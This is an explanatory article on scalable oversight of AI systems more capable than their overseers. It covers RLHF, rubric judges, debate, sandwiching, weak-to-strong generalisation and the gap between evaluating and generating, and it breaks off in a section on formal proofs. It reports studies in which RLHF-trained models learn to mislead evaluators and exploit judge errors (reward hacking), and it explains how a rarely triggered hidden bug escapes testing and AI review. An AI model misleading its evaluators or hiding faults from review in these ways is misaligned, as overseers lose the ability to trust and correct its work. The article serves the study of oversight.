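# Scalable oversight through task decomposition and the gap between evaluating and generating

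## Supervising a system more capable than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train today's language models largely by having a person or a program score the model's work and making highly scored behaviour more likely. This training works only as well as the scores do. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call for supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

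Many proposed methods rely on the structure of the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note that it helps if a problem breaks down into simpler subproblems or if an answer is easier to evaluate than to generate. Researchers don't yet know how far either property holds for the work of advanced systems, and much of the field's theory and experiment bears on this question.

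The overseer is the person or trusted model responsible for judging the work of a more capable system. The overseer acts as the judge when giving a verdict on a single answer. The generator is the system that produces the answer. Ground truth is the correct verdict, which experimenters know in a test but the overseer does not know in real use.

### How a model learns from verdicts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the generator's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the generator so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. $R^*$ is the reward for what the developers actually want, such as a correct program. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person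 with limited time gives. $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic imitation of that rating, and the only one of the three that training directly increases.

Some methods use feedback from sources other than a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model rates outputs against written principles, though Burns and colleagues point out that it still uses an initial phase of RLHF. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a correct final answer or a passed unit test (a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result). *RubricHub* (2026) notes that such rewards require tasks with a clear ground truth.

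Rubrics extend the approach to open-ended work. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model decides for each one whether the response meets it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compute the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $V_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, negative for faults. A response that meets every positive criterion and shows none of the faults scores 1. The rubric makes each judgement smaller, but the judge still has to get $V_j$ right.

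### When the judge cannot recognise good work

Burns and colleagues write that RLHF is very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. When they cannot, training strengthens whatever looks good to them. The generator then learns to score well by exploiting the evaluators' errors instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. LessWrong's reference page *Scalable Oversight* lists a training signal that models cannot easily hack among the field's aims.

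Wen and colleagues observed this without trying to build a deceptive model. For their programming task, they first studied how people check code and found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Human evaluators then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote less readable programs, with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. In a second task, which used questions about long stories with two possible answers each, one version of the training raised the error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

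The models were small and are now old, and the programming reward was designed to resemble a hurried reviewer. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but poor evidence of how strong it is in current systems.

Training with a more accurate judge also does not always produce a better model. Plesner and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges, and measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models. On one set of medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok 4.20. Very weak judges could still do harm, and one left the smallest model scoring well below its level before training. Because the study used the opinion of frontier models as its standard throughout,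 it concerns tasks where some available judge can plausibly recognise good work, and leaves open what happens when none can.

### A change too long to read

Suppose a model rewrites the storage layer of a hospital's appointment system. The change is 60,000 lines long, and the model reports that the system behaves exactly as before. One engineer has two days to approve or reject the change, which is not enough time to read it all.

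Changes this large have already been made. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes moving Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, to another programming language, largely with a pre-release Anthropic model. The original code was 535,496 lines long without comments, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Willison (2026) mentions adversarial review among Sumner's techniques. Review is also under strain in more ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm where AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

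One option for the hospital's engineer is to split the question "Does the system behave as before?" into many smaller ones, such as whether the new lookup function returns the same result as the old one for a patient with no appointments. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers settle it. A subquestion that the overseer answers directly is a leaf. The engineer can answer any one leaf in minutes but will need models to answer most of the rest. Subquestions about individual files may not settle the original question, because two files can each look right but fail together, for example if one stores times in universal time and the other reads them as local time. Unless some subquestion covers how the files work together, the engineer will find no problem in any leaf even though the system is broken.

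The other option is to have a second model look for faults. Suppose it reports that a booking made for the night the clocks go back lands in the wrong hour, and names the line responsible. The engineer can check this by making that booking in a test copy, though finding the bug might have taken weeks. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses a model-written codebase to make this point, and calls the general principle "evaluation is easier than generation". The evaluation–generation gap is how much more easily or accurately someone can judge a proposed answer than produce a correct one. In the example, the engineer judges a bug report, which is much smaller than the change itself. A confirmed report proves the change faulty, but an absence of reports proves very little unless the second model is good at finding bugs and its training encourages it to report them.

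The engineer needs any such procedure to be complete and sound, two terms from the theory of proofs. A procedure is complete if a generator with a correct claim can get it accepted, and sound if the judge rejects false claims with high probability. Rejecting every change over 1,000 lines is perfectly sound for those changes but useless, because it also rejects the correct ones. Approving any change that passes two simple tests is nearly complete but badly unsound. Wen and colleagues' results show that soundness got worse under training. On story questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

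The engineer's verdict can also serve two purposes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes oversight as a training method, which should make honesty the model's best policy, from oversight as a check during use, which should catch bad outputs. An occasional mistaken verdict does more harm in training, where the generator gets many chances to learn what the mistake rewards.

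### Testing oversight when the answer is unknown

In real use, nobody can count the overseer's errors, because that requires the ground truth the overseer lacks. Researchers work around this by using human or model overseers weaker than the best available.

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design, sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experiment. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts score the result only after that. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works for non-experts on the first try, since a real overseer will have no experts to turn to afterwards. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that success would count as evidence because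 a protocol that lifts non-experts to expert level might, when used by experts, give reliable supervision beyond expert level. No sandwiching result can establish that last step, which is an extrapolation.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their first run. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best 66%, and the two together 75%. On questions about 5,000-word stories with a five-minute limit, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%. Help from an unreliable model closed much of the gap to expert performance, but participants were overconfident. When their pooled vote on exam questions reached maximum confidence, it was right 81% of the time. The sample was tiny, with four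 people per task after one unusually strong participant was excluded from each, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers will not.

A more recent version, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), is close to the hospital case. It has non-experts direct a model that builds software, and compares the results with those of expert supervision. It assesses a requirements document instead of the finished code, because reviewing a large codebase takes expertise and coding faults would make it hard to tell whether the model had understood the request.

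Human studies are slow, so many experiments use a weaker language model as the judge, on tasks with known answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is one example. Experimenters can weaken the judge by picking a less capable model or by hiding information from it, such as a story that only the generator may read. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a third method, which is to give a tool such as a calculator to the generator alone.

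Judge accuracy can then mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge that believes whatever it hears. Current models mostly argue for the right answer when free to choose, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight at all. They propose to measure the incentive instead, with the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that one. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so arguing for the true answer works slightly better. A credulous judge scores zero because it accepts whichever answer it hears argued. The measure assumes that a model told to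 argue for a falsehood behaves much as a truly dishonest model would.

Leike prefers a test that needs no expert. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, then show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, some with assistance and some without. In the hospital example, they would add a known bug to the change and see whether the engineer finds it. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that removing those signs could be hard.

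### Hoping for good generalisation instead

All of these methods try to improve the verdict. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead trains the strong model on flawed verdicts, in the hope that it will learn the right lesson anyway. The engineer would label changes as well as they could, with some errors, and the model would ideally learn from the labels whether code works rather than whether the engineer would approve it. Burns and colleagues suggest this could succeed because a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels need only draw out that knowledge. However, the model may learn to imitate the labeller, including the labeller's mistakes.

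*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this kind of supervision by training strong models on a weak model's labels and measuring how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on ground truth this closed. With GPT-4 as the strong model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half the gap on standard language tasks. The results were particularly poor on reward modelling, the task closest to judging. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap to training on ground truth persists, and that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the model trained on them when the data shift.

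Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treats the two approaches as compatible answers to the same problem. For instance, a rater could ask a model for critiques before choosing between two responses, and developers could then train only on the choices the rater felt sure of. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests that generalisation could be useful where evaluating is no easier than generating, but warns that relying on it where nobody can check the results takes a "leap of faith". The terminology is not quite settled. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* observes that, on a broad definition of scalable oversight, the weak-to-strong set-up looks more like a model of the oversight problem than a rival solution. Only the methods that improve the overseer's verdict use the structure of the task.

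| Method | What happens | Structure it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The overseer puts many subquestions to a model and combines the answers | Decomposition |
| Recursive reward modelling | Models trained on easier tasks help the overseer to evaluate harder ones | Evaluation–generation gap, with evaluation itself split into subtasks |
| Critique | A model points the overseer to a specific flaw | Evaluation–generation gap |
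| Debate | Two models argue opposing positions before a judge | Both |
| Interactive proof | A system supports its claim by answering the overseer's queries | Evaluation–generation gap |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model trains on a weaker overseer's flawed labels | None |

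## What it means for evaluating to be easier than generating

People mean several things when they say that evaluating is easier than generating. One is that evaluating takes less time, as when a bug report saves an engineer a long search. Gaps between evaluating and generating also differ in who does the checking, what kind of verdict the checker gives, and where the answers come from. There can be a large gap of one kind and no gap of another.

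### Four distinctions

Checking an answer may take less work than producing one, or it may be right more often, but one doesn't guarantee the other. The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment took almost no work to run and let wrong programs through. A reviewer who solves the whole problem again may be very accurate but save no time. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies how to combine quick checks with more demanding ones. A quick check scores each answer, and a policy then accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it for a more demanding check. The paper notes that a quick check can be calibrated, so that its scores match the real frequency of correct answers, and still be useless. If 20% of answers are right, a check that gives every answer a score of 0.2 is calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

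Who does the checking also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that earlier studies mostly had a language model check its own solutions, but oversight needs a person or a weaker model to check a stronger one. If the strong model is much better at evaluating than generating, it could check itself, but this is little help to an overseer who has no reason to trust its verdicts.

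Certifying an answer as correct demands more of a judge than ranking it against another. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) expresses ranking as $f(\text{true}) > f(\text{false})$ and certifying as $f(\text{true}) > \delta$, where $f$ is the judge's score and $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. Suppose a judge gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6 on an easy question, and 0.5 and 0.2 on a hard question. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept the right answer to the hard question also accepts the wrong answer to the easy one. The engineer has a single change to approve or reject, so a judge that can only rank is not enough.

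The last distinction is between ordinary answers and answers optimised to pass evaluation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier: whether it accepts a claim should track whether the claim is true, verifying should take much less work than generating, and a generator trained against it should not be able to earn reward systematically for false claims. The paper argues that only formally grounded domains have such verifiers today, and lists proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. Program execution belongs on that list only if the tests cover everything the developers want, and Wen and colleagues' two tests did not.

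All of this assumes that someone has already decided what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging an answer against a given standard from writing the standard. Writing the standard is itself a generation task, and models do it less well than judging. The paper also cites a contrary result, in which language models were better at writing correct test oracles (the parts of a software test that specify the expected result) than at telling which oracles were correct.

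### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Davidson and colleagues divide the gap into three kinds. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. The computational gap comes from problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and being able to write it. Researchers can score factual and computational answers against ground truth, but aesthetic ones are hard to measure objectively. Researchers can also trace facts to particular training data, so the paper concentrates on the factual gap.

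Its two basic quantities are

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\big[P_m(y^* \mid x, r)\big]$$

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(1 \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(0 \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\big]$$

Here $x$ and $r$ together pose a question, such as what the capital of France is. The true answer is $y^*$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a plausible wrong one. $U_G$ is the probability that model $m$ produces the true answer. $U_V$ is the probability that it gives the right verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) when a user proposes an answer that is wrong with probability $\alpha$. A model could score well on $U_V$ by always giving the commoner verdict, so the paper subtracts what that strategy would earn:

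$$U'_V = U_V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the correct score half the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $U_G = 0.50$, $U_V = 0.84$ and $U'_V = 0.34$. The corrected value $U'_V$ can't exceed 0.5 here, so it tests whether the model beats guessing, and subtracting $U_G$ from it would not be meaningful. The practical benefit is clearer when two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If both ask the model to check, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

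In another version of the measure, the model judges its own answers. Here $\alpha$ is set to the model's error rate, $1 - U_G$, the verification score is written $U_{SV}$, and the gap is $\Delta = U_{SV} - U_G$. This version doesn't correct for constant verdicts, so a model that is right 10% of the time and calls every answer wrong would get $\Delta = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ without being able to verify anything.

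Davidson and colleagues investigated where the factual gap comes from by training eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models saw only paraphrased statements of each fact and never the test questions. All eight learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap closed with further training in most models, though one small model kept it throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

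After training that updated a fact, the models produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. For updated facts, the models' answers were therefore more reliable than their verdicts, which reverses the usual gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this on music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

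### Problems that are quick to check

The computational gap has the most developed theory. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve that quickly. Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but for NP this depends on P and NP being different. Most researchers believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

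A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a computer confirms that each point appears once and that the 20 links between them exist. To find a route by trial and error, it may have to try $19!/2$ orders, or about 60 million billion, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The quick check requires a proposed route, and nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that a network has none. Similarly, it is usually easier to check a bug report than to confirm that a code change contains no bugs.

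A model may be able to learn the checking without learning the searching. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a kind of judge where it seems least likely. An implicit reward model takes its score from the same probabilities that a language model uses to write:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

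The model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ after training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ before it, and $\beta$ is a constant. Raising an answer's score means raising its probability, but the score reflects only the change relative to the probability before training, so a correct answer can score well and still be unlikely. By the theorem, the model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while its total probability of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$ the factor is about 2.7, so a model that began with one chance in a billion of answering correctly would still have fewer than three in a billion.

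In the accompanying experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer real Hamiltonian cycles to sequences of points that were not cycles. On unseen graphs, it picked the real cycle in 99.3% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%, but it failed to generate a single correct cycle. Both the test and the theorem concern ranking answers to the same question, so neither shows that the model could verify a cycle presented alone.

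### Measuring the gap in language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap through what a verifier can do for a generator:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of generator $f$'s answers. The verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, the function $w$ turns scores into weights, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator's output after this reweighting. If $w$ keeps accepted answers and drops the rest, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Lu and colleagues use this simpler quantity and call it verifier gain. A relative version divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, so going from 90% to 95% counts as half the possible improvement. Neither measure accounts for how much work checking takes.

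Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of up to 72 billion parameters and had the models score them. On trivia questions, the gap between evaluating and generating stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On mathematics, almost no method of checking their own work helped the smallest models. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on answers those models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for larger and smaller models.

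The theory predicts a large gap between evaluating and generating for Sudoku. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%, but smaller models in the family gained nothing, so an efficient check can exist without a given judge being able to carry it out.

When one model generated outputs and another checked them, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did, because a stronger generator's remaining errors were harder to detect. Overseeing a more capable system pairs a weak verifier with a strong generator, and both conditions reduce the gap. Song and colleagues warn that a smaller model checking a larger one does not always produce a positive gap. The models they tested are now old, and separate evidence is needed to show whether the gap extends to hard real work.

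The trivia result seems to conflict with the factual gap that Davidson and colleagues found, probably because the two experiments gave the judge different kinds of wrong answers. Song and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which it would presumably rate as plausible, having just produced them. Davidson and colleagues mainly used wrong answers from outside the model, and found a gap only for facts that the model had encountered often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall. Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks, also got larger gains on mathematical and logical problems than on questions of specialist or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

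### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. How far to trust an acceptance depends on how often the generator is right. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

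The judge's accuracy is 90% in every row. In the last row, rejecting everything would be 99% accurate, so the judge scores below zero on Davidson and colleagues' corrected measure ($0.90 - 0.99 = -0.09$). It is still of some use as a filter, because an accepted answer is about eight times as likely to be right as an unfiltered one, but it is nearly worthless for certifying that an answer is right. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at the last row's success rate, the judge would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 1,000.

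Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this effect in mathematical training data. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a fail, 28% of the passed solutions were wrong. On problems that needed five to eight attempts, 49% were wrong. Two language models rechecked this last group and judged only 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong, so developers who relied on them would have underestimated the error rate. *NOVA* (2026) derives the same trend for AI systems that search for new knowledge. As valid discoveries get rarer, even a small rate of false acceptance lets invalid ones dominate.

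The 10% in the example also depends on the model being judged. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the tests is correlated with the model's accuracy. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions, which made their errors easy to reject. Wrong solutions from strong generators contained an early mistake followed by otherwise consistent reasoning, and verifiers accepted more of them.

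Now suppose the generator learns from the judge's verdicts, and the judge's mistakes are consistent, so that it always accepts the same tenth of wrong answers and always rejects the same tenth of correct ones. Developers take a generator that is right 20% of the time and retrain it to imitate its accepted answers perfectly. The new generator is right 69% of the time, and the judge accepts everything it produces. The share of wrong answers the judge accepts has risen from 10% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed. Filtering no longer improves accuracy, so the gap between this generator and this judge is zero, and further rounds of the same training can't remove the remaining 31% of wrong answers. A generator that started out right 1% of the time would end up wrong 92% of the time, with every answer accepted.

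A generator that imitates accepted answers keeps the same proportion of right and wrong answers. One that searches for answers the judge will accept may not, since a falsehood that passes may be easier to find than the truth. Suppose it still gets 20% of 1,000 answers right, but all its wrong answers now pass. The judge then accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and all 800 wrong ones, so only 18% of accepted answers are right, compared with 20% without a judge.

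An evaluator's random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, choosing the top-scored of 4,096 answers still achieved half the gain of a perfect judge when the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Reward hacking, a risk that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also raises, requires mistakes that a generator can find and repeat.

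### Models that check each other

A judge from another model family, meaning one with a different developer or design, may have different blind spots. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when models checked answers from other families than when they checked their own or those of closely related models. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own work, perhaps because they already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's.

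A verifier may not need to be larger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) had one model read another's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the reading model. It scored this signal by the chance that a random wrong answer is rated more improbable than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. On multiple-choice exam questions, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for one based on the answering model's own uncertainty. Pairs of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models from different families did as well as pairs with a much stronger verifier, though a stronger verifier helped on open-ended trivia.

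This supports oversight less than it first appears to. Models of equal size can differ in ability, and in one of the best pairs the verifier answered 72% of the exam questions correctly while the generator answered only 56%. Gorbett and Jana did not test any verifier weaker than its generator. The signal also ranks answers without establishing that any of them is correct. On school arithmetic it reached only 0.62. Having the verifier solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers reached 0.90, but that method relies on the verifier's ability to generate correct answers.

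Training several models together can also narrow the gap between evaluating and generating. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models from different families answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They then used the last answer as a reference for training all three. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average, and the measured gap shrank by 26–40%. The smaller gap is an improvement here, provided that the models have learned to produce more of the answers they could already recognise as correct.

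Cross-checking loses its value when models share errors. In one of Gorbett and Jana's model pairs, where the two models were nearly equally accurate on trivia, the signal fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Models with different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of judging model made many of the same mistakes.

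Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. Across ten language-model judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated sources gives the same result:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

However large $n$ gets, the value stays below $1/\rho$, or about 4.8. Correlated errors matter considerably even with two judges. If we use the generator that is right 1% of the time and accept an answer only when two judges like those described above both accept it, 45% of accepted answers are right when the judges' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.21, about 22% are right, and if the judges always err together, 8% are, the same as with one judge.

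Models' errors may well become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between more accurate models and between models that share a developer or base design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples before relying on a consensus. An overseer can do that only for tasks where someone can still establish the right answer.

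## Does the gap hold for the work that needs oversight?

Much of the case for relying on the evaluation–generation gap concerns one job in particular: alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, proposed while at OpenAI that models should generate most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was similarly hopeful about delegating work to AI in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Their reasoning comes down to four claims:

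1. In most fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
2. This is also true of alignment research.
3. It stays true when the generator is more capable than the judge.
4. People can therefore safely use AI work that they could not have produced.

Leike needs the gap to last only until models can do a great deal of useful alignment research, and other models may help humans evaluate work in the meantime. Even so, the evidence about the gap is much better for ordinary fields than for alignment research or for judging a more capable system.

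### The evidence from ordinary fields

Leike's examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Christiano appeals to experience in research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

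The most relevant figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that sent some submissions to two separate committees. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees made the same decision 77% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because the conference rejects most submissions. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. The observed agreement is therefore about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two committees can also agree on a paper whose conclusions are false. Leike therefore limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

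John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that verifying is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists get it from problems in NP, so they have learned only that verifying is easier for problems that are easy to verify. A reply to the post extends the point to everyday life. People mostly outsource tasks whose results they can check, so they have little experience of delegating tasks whose results they can't.

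In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that ordinary shopping goes worse than Leike and Christiano suppose. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would find it was worse than it needed to be, in ways he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. One commenter replied that a buyer with little time can still benefit greatly from a purchase, even if much more research would have turned up a better product. Leike's example of nutritional supplements supports Wentworth, since checking them takes laboratory equipment and the market is full of supplements that lack the ingredients on the label.

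Both sides could be right about shopping, since a buyer may rank two phones correctly and still overlook a fault they share. Usually this does the buyer little harm. The hospital's engineer, who must approve or reject a 60,000-line change to the appointment system, has much more to lose from an unnoticed fault.

### One flaw, or none at all

Wentworth's own counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Almost any programmer can do this, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops. Several commenters answered that a judge doesn't have to accept every program. If the judge wants a program that stops, one without loops or recursive calls will do, and the judge can send back anything harder to follow.

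The argument then moved to a more general source of difficulty. Let $F(x)$ mean that the hospital's new system mishandles input $x$. The engineer might have to judge either of these claims:

$$\exists x\; F(x) \qquad\qquad \forall x\; \neg F(x)$$

A reviewer needs only one example to show that a booking program can fail, such as a booking on the night the clocks go back. To show that it never fails, the reviewer has to rule out failure on every possible booking. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that engineers spend years writing the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. That is true of checking that pages load and photographs appear, but checking that no outsider can steal a user's password means considering every request an outsider might send.

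Testing helps with claims of this kind only up to a point. If the new system mishandles one booking in a million, 10,000 random test bookings have about a 1% chance of including a bad one. Even three million would miss the fault about 5% of the time. Random testing is no use against someone who deliberately made the fault depend on a rare trigger. If the system misbehaves only when a patient's name contains a particular string of 12 letters, testers would have about 95 million billion strings to try.

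A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Another replied that an attacker can concentrate on one hidden weakness while a defender has to cover everything, but that the defender can delegate the search. Once an AI system claims to have found a vulnerability, checking a correct claim is easy in practice. The commenter who replied had looked at results from a contest for programs that look innocent but do something harmful, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out. If the judge still can't follow the explanation, the system can carry out the attack to demonstrate it.

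One reply was that people would rarely notice a flaw too subtle to verify, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Another was that, although reported flaws are easy to confirm, an AI system will at some point stop reporting them as the engineer fixes each one. The engineer then has to decide whether the code is sound or the system has just failed to find the remaining flaws.

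How much the silence is worth depends on how good the search is. Suppose one change in five contains a serious bug, and the reviewing model finds such a bug 80% of the time. If the model reports nothing, the chance that the change contains one falls from 20% to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 0.05$$

If the model finds only half of such bugs, the chance falls to 11%. If someone hid the bug so well that the model would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still 18%, and the engineer has learned almost nothing from the review. The engineer could estimate the model's detection rate by planting known bugs, but the estimate would apply only to bugs about as well hidden as the planted ones.

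### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof turns a claim about every case into a single object that a computer can check. If $S$ is the statement that no booking goes wrong and $\pi$ is a proposed proof of it, the judge needs to confirm only that

$$\text{Check}(\pi, S) = 1$$

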